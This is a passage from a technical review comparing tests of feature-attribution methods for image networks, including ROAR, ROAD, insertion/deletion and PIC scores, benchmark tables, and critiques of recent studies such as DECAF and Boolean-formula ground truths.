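*Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges both problems and adds a measure called compactness. This measure uses how often the right answer still beats the alternative, a rate that cannot exceed 100%, and gives small selections more weight. On compactness, the method beat IG for some kinds of parts and fell slightly behind it for others. Choosing small budgets more often during training put the method ahead of IG but lowered its benchmark score.

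## Which methods do better in tests, 2018 to 2026

When researchers compared RISE, Sobol and HSIC with saliency maps and Integrated Gradients, the methods ranked differently on deletion than on insertion. Both tests also score the network's output on altered images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers have since tried retraining the network on such images, combining many measures, and training networks whose correct explanations they could work out in advance.

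### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

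A good attribution identifies the pixels a network needs, so if those pixels are removed and a new network is trained on the altered images, lower accuracy is better. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, and removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the images being unlike its training images, not from lost information. This is strong evidence that a deletion score does not measure how much information the removed pixels held.

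| Method | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation | Worse than removing random pixels, on all three datasets |
| SmoothGrad applied to each of these | Also no better than random, and worse than a single map for the gradient and IG |
| Single maps with squared scores | Slightly better than random |
| SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad | Far better than random |

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both used 15 copies.

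The gradient result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it looks, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient. This puts pixels with strongly negative gradients last, even though changing them also affects the output. An ordinary saliency map uses the gradient's absolute value, which ranks pixels in the same order as its square, so it should do about as well as the squared gradient, slightly better than random. They also computed IG with only 25 steps, too few for an accurate result on a large image network.

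ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the attributions. If two groups of pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one, the retrained network can use the other after the first is removed, so its accuracy stays high even though the attribution was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and removed several different fractions of the pixels, so that accuracy would drop once both groups were gone.

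*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR with eight methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. Grad-CAM did best, along with two of the paper's own methods, which prune the network separately for each image. IG did poorly.

Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion, LIME or RISE. ROAR needs an attribution for every training image, so including such methods would take a great deal of computation. For the 1.33 million images in their ImageNet test, RISE with 8,000 masks would need more than ten billion forward passes, compared with 33 million forward passes and as many backward passes for IG with 25 steps.

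### Reading the class from the missing pixels

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, a correct attribution marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can infer the object's side from the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score.

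Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described this leak with mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is its class and M is the mask of removed pixels. The left side is the information about the class available to the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class by itself. The third is what the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the grey pixels are easy to spot, the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

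To measure how much information about the class the masks leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to IG, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. Random masks carry no information about the class, so this leak may partly explain why the gradient and IG did worse than random in the 2018 test.

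Their remedy is to make the removed pixels hard to spot. They replace each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their values come from solving the equations together. The table shows how closely rankings of eight gradient-based methods agreed under different versions of the test, where 1 is perfect agreement.

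| Rankings compared | Filled with a fixed colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels removed first or last, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important pixels removed first or last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important removed first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

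When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a method's rank depended almost entirely on details of the test. With the better filling, retraining the network hardly changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped that step and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

The new filling also changed the order of the methods. Among four versions of IG, the one with SmoothGrad came first, followed by plain IG, the squared version and VarGrad, whereas in 2018 the squared version and VarGrad had been far ahead. The filling is not the only reason for the reversal, because plain IG had already come first of the four on CIFAR-10 with the fixed colour and retraining.

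Versions of a test can agree and still be unfair, since they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry attributions. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information. In a picture made of pairs of identical pixels, removing one pixel from every pair removes half the pixels but no information, while removing both pixels from half the pairs removes half the pixels and half the information. With a smooth map, the test is more likely to remove both pixels in a pair. This may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects in the 2018 images while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

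### Disagreement in practice

Krishna and colleagues found low rank correlations between explanation methods. They also interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered explanations that disagreed in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that people who face such disagreements have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

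Krishna and colleagues suggest developing better measures to identify which explanation is reliable. This is difficult because, as Rong and colleagues' results show, measures that differ only in the order of removal can disagree completely. The 2023 paper instead trains the model so that different methods give more similar explanations, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement.

That could make a new model easier to work with, but it cannot show which explanation of an existing model was right. Agreement between methods does not guarantee a correct answer either. Occlusion and IG gave matching results on the example networks U and V, but neither revealed the difference between the two networks.

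### Three networks and eleven datasets

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared ten gradient-based methods with occlusion. They used ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, and three kinds of network: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, a vision transformer (ViT), and the image half of CLIP. For every dataset, they ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. Weighting all eleven datasets equally gives these averages for five of the methods, where 1 is best and 11 is worst:

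| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| IG | 5.8 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Occlusion | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the ViT and occlusion on CLIP. Occlusion beat IG on all three networks. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that gradients are less reliable on CLIP because it is trained to match images with text rather than to separate classes, but they did not test this explanation directly.

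The averages hide large differences between measures. These are the winners on ImageNet:

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM, 0.630 | Grad-CAM, 0.525 | IG with SmoothGrad, 0.397 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | Guided IG, 0.038 | Guided IG, 0.068 | IDGI, 0.062 |
| PIC (higher is better) | Grad-CAM, 0.724 | Grad-CAM, 0.708 | Grad-CAM, 0.595 |
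| Sensitivity (lower is better) | Occlusion, 0.000 | IG with SmoothGrad, 0.152 | IDGI, 0.153 |

Guided IG is a version of IG that chooses its path according to the size of the gradients. PIC restores the highest-scoring regions of a blurred image, as insertion does, but tracks the amount of information restored instead of the number of pixels. Sensitivity measures robustness to small changes in the image.

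On all three networks, IG had better insertion and deletion scores than occlusion, but occlusion had better PIC scores. On ResNet-50, the insertion scores were 0.320 for IG and 0.248 for occlusion, and the PIC scores were 0.422 and 0.624. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score on ResNet-50 but the worst deletion score, 0.165. This fits Novello and colleagues' observation that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp maps do better on deletion.

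Two problems make the average ranks less trustworthy. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* includes a sixth measure, AIC, which records whether the network classifies the partly restored image correctly. AIC and PIC measure different things but have identical values in every row, so one column is probably a copy of the other and the average counts the same result twice. Some ranks also differ between the main paper and the supplement. Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is 2.67 in the main paper and 4.50 in the supplement.

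Occlusion's perfect sensitivity score on ResNet-50 also looks wrong. Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to the fact that occlusion uses no random numbers, but the plain gradient uses none either and scored 0.477. Occlusion also scored 0.467 on the ViT, so an error in the calculation seems more likely.

The remaining measure, infidelity, compares the change in output predicted from the scores with the actual change. Kowsar and colleagues first rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which discards the sign and size that the predictions depend on. For f = x₁ − x₂, the gradients 1 and −1 predict every change exactly, but rescaling turns them into 1 and 0, which would mean that x₂ has no effect. The rescaling may explain why infidelity hardly differed between methods, and it weakens the paper's conclusion that faithfulness and robustness are unrelated.

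Small differences in average rank are also weak evidence that one method is better. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient had identical insertion, deletion and PIC scores on both transformers, probably because these transformers have no ReLU units for Guided Backpropagation to modify. Yet the two methods' average ranks on CLIP differed, at 7.50 and 5.83. Occlusion's lead of 0.4 over Grad-CAM on CLIP is therefore weak evidence, while Grad-CAM's much larger lead on the ViT is more convincing.

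### The size of the occlusion square

Occlusion's low insertion score may say more about the chosen settings than about the method. Kowsar and colleagues covered squares of 10 by 10 pixels, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had used squares of 64 by 64. Both groups also tested Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues | Insertion, Kowsar and colleagues |
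|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.677 | 0.630 |
| Occlusion | 0.662 | 0.248 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly changed, so other differences between the studies probably do not explain most of occlusion's fall. The most likely cause is the smaller square, because covering a small patch often has little effect. Occlusion's deletion score improved from 0.142 to 0.073 between the same two studies, as expected from a sharper map. Its two insertion scores differ by 0.41, more than the 0.13 between IG and the plain gradient in the newer study.

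### Tests that favour their own kind

A method has an advantage when a test repeats part of its calculation. *DECAF* (You, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence of this. Its method extends occlusion. For each patch, it makes a copy of the photograph without that patch, then gradually reveals the photograph and the copy, starting both from the same uninformative image. At each stage, it subtracts the network's output for the copy from its output for the photograph. The patch's score is the average of these differences, after setting to zero any that have the opposite sign to the last one. If the differences at three equally weighted stages are −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, DECAF gives a score of about 0.17, while occlusion gives 0.3.

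One study compared rankings of image parts with the measured effects of changing them, using ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a ViT. One test deleted each of 16 patches from ImageNet photographs. The other used FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds built from separate parts, and changed the parts differently from DECAF. KernelSHAP had the highest correlation on ImageNet, 0.447, but only 0.299 on FunnyBirds, slightly below RISE.

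You's paper lists KernelSHAP's ImageNet result separately because KernelSHAP deletes the same patches as the test, which the paper describes as an advantage that DECAF lacks. But DECAF's last stage on ImageNet also deletes these patches. That stage alone, which is occlusion without the sign, scored 0.371, close to the full method's 0.379. On FunnyBirds, the extra stages raised the score from 0.324 to 0.406. FunnyBirds is therefore the fairer test, and every method that perturbs the input beat IG on it. You's test used 512 masks for RISE instead of the usual thousands, so RISE might have scored higher with more.

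The best version of IG also depended on the dataset. Ordinary IG beat a variant called IG-U on FunnyBirds (0.271 against 0.200) but lost to it on ImageNet (0.242 against 0.295).

The search methods of Gu and colleagues come even closer to optimising the test itself, in their case insertion. In their tests on vision-language models, however, the deletion score also favoured the search, although the search did not optimise it. The model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions about whether an object was in a picture:

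| Method | Uses gradients | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search starting from TRACE (own method) | No | 0.935 | 0.367 |
| IGOS++ | Yes | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| LLaVA-CAM | Yes | 0.765 | 0.774 |

The two gradient-based methods, IGOS++ and LLaVA-CAM, did surprisingly badly. Each had nearly equal insertion and deletion scores, which suggests that their maps ordered the regions little better than chance. With a random order, both tests show the model random sets of regions, so the two scores should be about equal. The search's advantage here is too large to dismiss as a product of the insertion measure.

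Localisation tests give higher scores to methods that mark objects, even when the network relies on something else, like the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" picture. You also used ImageNet-9, whose pictures keep the object and change the background, and looked for cases where changing only the background changed the prediction or made the correct class much less likely. In such cases, a localisation test would give a faithful map a lower score for marking the background. PIC, which Kowsar and colleagues call a localisation measure, avoids this problem because it tracks the network's output and does not compare the map with the object's position.

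### The cost of each score

Speed depends on both the method and the size of the network. In You's ImageNet tests, IG with 32 steps took 29 milliseconds per image, DECAF with nine stages took 66, and RISE and KernelSHAP with 512 masks each took about 217. IG used 50 gigabytes of memory, compared with 11 to 14 for the methods that needed only outputs.

On DINOv2, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, You reports that five-stage DECAF matched IG with 32 steps and ran 4.75 times as fast. But IG with 16 steps scored slightly higher than both (0.222, against 0.215 for DECAF and 0.213 for IG with 32 steps) and took half as long as IG with 32 steps. DECAF ran 2.4 times as fast as IG with 16 steps.

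Gu and colleagues similarly found that one TRACE mask for Qwen2.5-VL-3B took 16 seconds and 7 gigabytes of memory, while IGOS++ took 22 seconds and 35 gigabytes, or 18 gigabytes with memory-saving settings. Methods that use only a model's outputs can therefore be practical for large models, even when they need many forward passes.

### Tests with known answers

Logical formulas let researchers define the correct explanation in advance. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and trained a network to compute each one with 100% accuracy. Every network had 12 true-or-false inputs, some of them irrelevant.

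The correct score of an input was defined as its degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one flips the answer. For "A or B" with both true, changing A alone has no effect, but once B is false, changing A flips the answer. So k is 1 and each input scores ½. For "A and B" with both true, k is 0 and each input scores 1.

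This definition is reasonable, but an earlier test by Tritscher and colleagues counted an input as relevant only if changing it alone mattered, so neither input in "A or B" would count. Occlusion matches the earlier definition and gives both inputs 0, as it did for min(1, x₁ + x₂), whereas IG gives each ½. The choice of ground truth can therefore affect which method looks correct.

The main test compared each input's share of the total score with its share of the responsibility. On formulas with ten variables that included "not" and "exclusive or", IG and saliency maps came much closer to the true shares of responsibility than KernelSHAP did. B-ReX, the researchers' own method, was the most accurate. It uses only outputs, but it also estimates responsibility, the quantity the test measures. With the earlier definition, the plain saliency map did better than B-ReX on one formula, finding exactly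 the relevant inputs in 77% of cases, compared with 64% for B-ReX.

KernelSHAP's poor result is partly due to its settings. On a simple "and" formula, it found exactly the relevant inputs in 7% of cases, while another program that estimates Shapley values by sampling did so in 88%. Both estimate the same quantity, so the difference must come from how they estimate it. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues used a software library's default settings. With 12 inputs there are 4,096 possible masks, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly.

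Exact Shapley values would not remove the whole problem. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If both inputs are true and the baseline has both false, the first input to change raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. Each input's effect averages to 0 over the two orders, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet changing either input alone would flip the output, so each has a responsibility of 1.

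The table collects the results that include both kinds of method. The scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | ImageNet insertion, ResNet-50 | FunnyBirds, correlation | ImageNet patches, correlation | Formulas, divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or saliency map | 0.187 | not tested | not tested | 0.122 |
| IG | 0.320 | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | not tested | 0.197 | 0.341 | 0.109 |
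| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.324 | 0.371 | not tested |
| RISE, 512 masks | not tested | 0.302 | 0.179 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | not tested | 0.299 | 0.447 | 0.303 |
| New method, tested by its own authors | none | 0.406 (DECAF) | 0.379 (DECAF) | 0.072 (B-ReX) |

IG beat occlusion on insertion, where the occlusion squares were very small, but lost to it in both of You's tests. KernelSHAP beat IG in both those tests but did much worse than IG on the formulas, where KernelSHAP's sampling was poor. RISE beat IG on FunnyBirds but lost to it on ImageNet patches. DECAF and B-ReX have the best scores in two columns, but no outside group has run those comparisons.
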